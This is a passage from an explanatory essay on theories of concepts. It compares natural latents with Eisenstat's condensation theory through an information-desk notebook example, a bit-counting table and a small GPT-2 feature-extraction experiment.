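One defender of natural abstractions replied that agents can have different goals, as long as those goals require fairly general abilities. A narrow agent may use only a few of the limited set of natural abstractions in its environment, but an agent that can do almost anything will need nearly all of them. Another commenter suggested letting A and B play on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's division to predict its moves.

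The game also shows how goals can create redundancy. At the start the squares are independent, so none provides information about another. Once either A or B has finished playing alone, an observer can tell which of them played from any one of the 18 squares, out of 36, where their finished boards differ. The division into top and bottom was useful to A before it was redundant in the world, and it became redundant because A acted on it.

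Usefulness explains "I" and "now" well, since Perry argues that people need them to act. It also explains why engineers would form a concept of the first person on Mars, who will need a spacesuit. But a copy of the wedding ring is as useful as the original for everything people normally do with rings. Only the original serves the purpose of keeping the ring used at the wedding, though that purpose already includes the concept of that particular ring, so it can't explain where the concept came from.

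### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) makes questions part of the mathematics. A post by Abram Demski, also called *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a fixed list, and clerks find the answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch, regardless of how much storage or thinking that takes.

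If two answers rely on the same information, putting that information in its own notebook, tagged with both questions, is more efficient. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each notebook explained them separately, the clerk would have to fetch the explanation twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in bits. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read under three ways of storing the words.

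| Question | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, for all three words | Topic stored only for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The middle column reaches the minimum for every question. In this theory, a concept consists of information and the questions it is relevant to. Storing information under the wrong questions, even if the information itself is right, makes some answers require more than the minimum.

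Eisenstat proved that if two people's notebooks both come close to the minimum for every set of questions, the notebooks approximately correspond. The correspondence is cleanest when one groups each notebook with all the others that have at least the same tags. So, as in the theorem about natural latents, people can arrive at matching concepts without consulting each other, provided they start from the same questions.

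*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that one can build a set of notebooks from a natural latent, with at most twice the error. Conversely, the notebooks that bear on more than one variable in a group together form a latent that satisfies mediation and weak redundancy for that group. The main gain from condensation is that it allows many overlapping latents of different scope instead of a single one for all the parts.

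### Storing a concept for three questions

Condensation is better suited to concepts that few questions need. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, and 30 bits about a wedding ring help to answer only three of them. If a visitor asks one question at random, storing those bits in a notebook tagged for the three questions adds an average of 30 × 3/1,000 = 0.09 bits to what the clerks fetch. A notebook that they always fetch would add 30 bits every time. Keeping a separate copy for each of the three questions would also add 0.09 bits on average, but if a visitor asked all three, the clerks would fetch 90 bits instead of 30.

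In the ideal case, the best arrangement of notebooks doesn't depend on how often visitors ask a question. This helps the mouse too, because "Is this a cat?" only has to be on the list, however rarely it comes up.

A notebook can have just one tag. Demski thinks natural latents exclude the information in such a notebook, because it isn't present in more than one place. Condensation could therefore store the single bit that distinguishes the original ring from its copy. However, Demski describes the contents of one-tag notebooks as the noise left after everything shared has been stored elsewhere. For a series of coin tosses, the coin's bias goes in a notebook for all the tosses, and the one-tag notebooks record how each toss landed. Condensation can store the fact that this ring was at the wedding, but it treats that fact the same way as the fact that the seventh toss was heads.

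The difference between the two is that someone cares about the ring, and condensation can represent this only through its list of questions. Demski suggests treating the theory's starting variables as the questions that interest us. A jeweller's list might not include "Which of these was at the wedding?", and Eisenstat's theorem doesn't guarantee that the jeweller and the owner will have matching concepts. The theory explains how to organise answers efficiently, but not why anyone asks those questions.

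The concept of the first person on Mars may not need its own notebook, because a clerk can work it out from the notebooks on Mars, people and space travel. But the theory doesn't yet explain how people combine concepts into new ones, and Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that it does not clarify phenomena like grammar. It doesn't help with "I" either, because the clerks all have the same notebooks, yet each would answer "Which clerk am I?" differently.

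### How far condensation has got

An early experiment shows that the choice of questions affects how well narrow concepts perform. Kirchner gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, lists of five random words followed by the first word again. The first word could be any of 50. Kirchner then used different methods to extract four yes/no concepts from the model's internal activity and measured how many bits they would save.

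A sparse autoencoder, the sort of tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, produced concepts such as "the first word is 'gym'", which apply to about 2 percent of the lists. Principal component analysis, an older method, produced vague concepts that each applied to about 20 percent. These scored better because four such broad concepts can provide up to 2.9 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word, while four detectors for single words provide about 0.56 bits in total.

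With room for only four concepts, broad categories score higher than concepts of individual words. The single-word concepts would do better if most questions were about "gym". The autoencoder did better than the older method on real story openings. Kirchner has not yet tested the theory's central claim, that two good sets of notebooks match.

Eisenstat's later post, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), discusses cases where two people's concepts match only loosely. One is a random walk, a sequence of positions in which each step goes up or down by chance. Two people can each summarise the walk by recording its position at a few moments, but they may choose different ones. Their concepts then won't correspond one to one, but each person can estimate any of their own values from a few of the other's. Similarly, historians may divide the same period at different dates.

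Demski lists other limitations of the theory. It ignores how much thinking is required, and some data cannot be condensed well, such as two coin tosses that together reveal something neither reveals alone. The rule for fetching notebooks is also rather artificial. If clerks could choose freely which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient method would be to write a separate answer to every question, and there would be no shared concepts. Demski suggests adding a penalty for storage, which would make shared notebooks worthwhile again.

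### What Wentworth and Lorell leave undone

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents the first mathematical piece of a future theory of concepts, and suggest that they may be the only rigorous progress on the central problem so far. They claim that information which travels far or lasts a long time must be redundant across many places or times. If this information also satisfies mediation, it is all the information that travels. By 2025 their main effort had shifted to finding the next piece.

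Wentworth and Lorell's list of open problems includes how to represent the information in a latent, and why people so often describe systems with diagrams of connected components, as engineers do for electronic circuits. Progress on these problems might help explain how "first", "person" and "Mars" combine into one concept, though they don't discuss such cases.

They also point out that natural latents might identify which variables belong in a scientific law without revealing the law that connects them. Le Verrier went wrong about Vulcan in this way, because he identified the right variable, Mercury's unexplained motion, but not the law that governed it.

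The wedding ring doesn't fit anything on their list. A commenter on the update suggested that some concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the kind of mind that has them and would not be natural to other minds. A child's attachment to the original blanket may involve such a concept, since the blanket and its copy behave identically and the difference matters only because the child cares which one it is.
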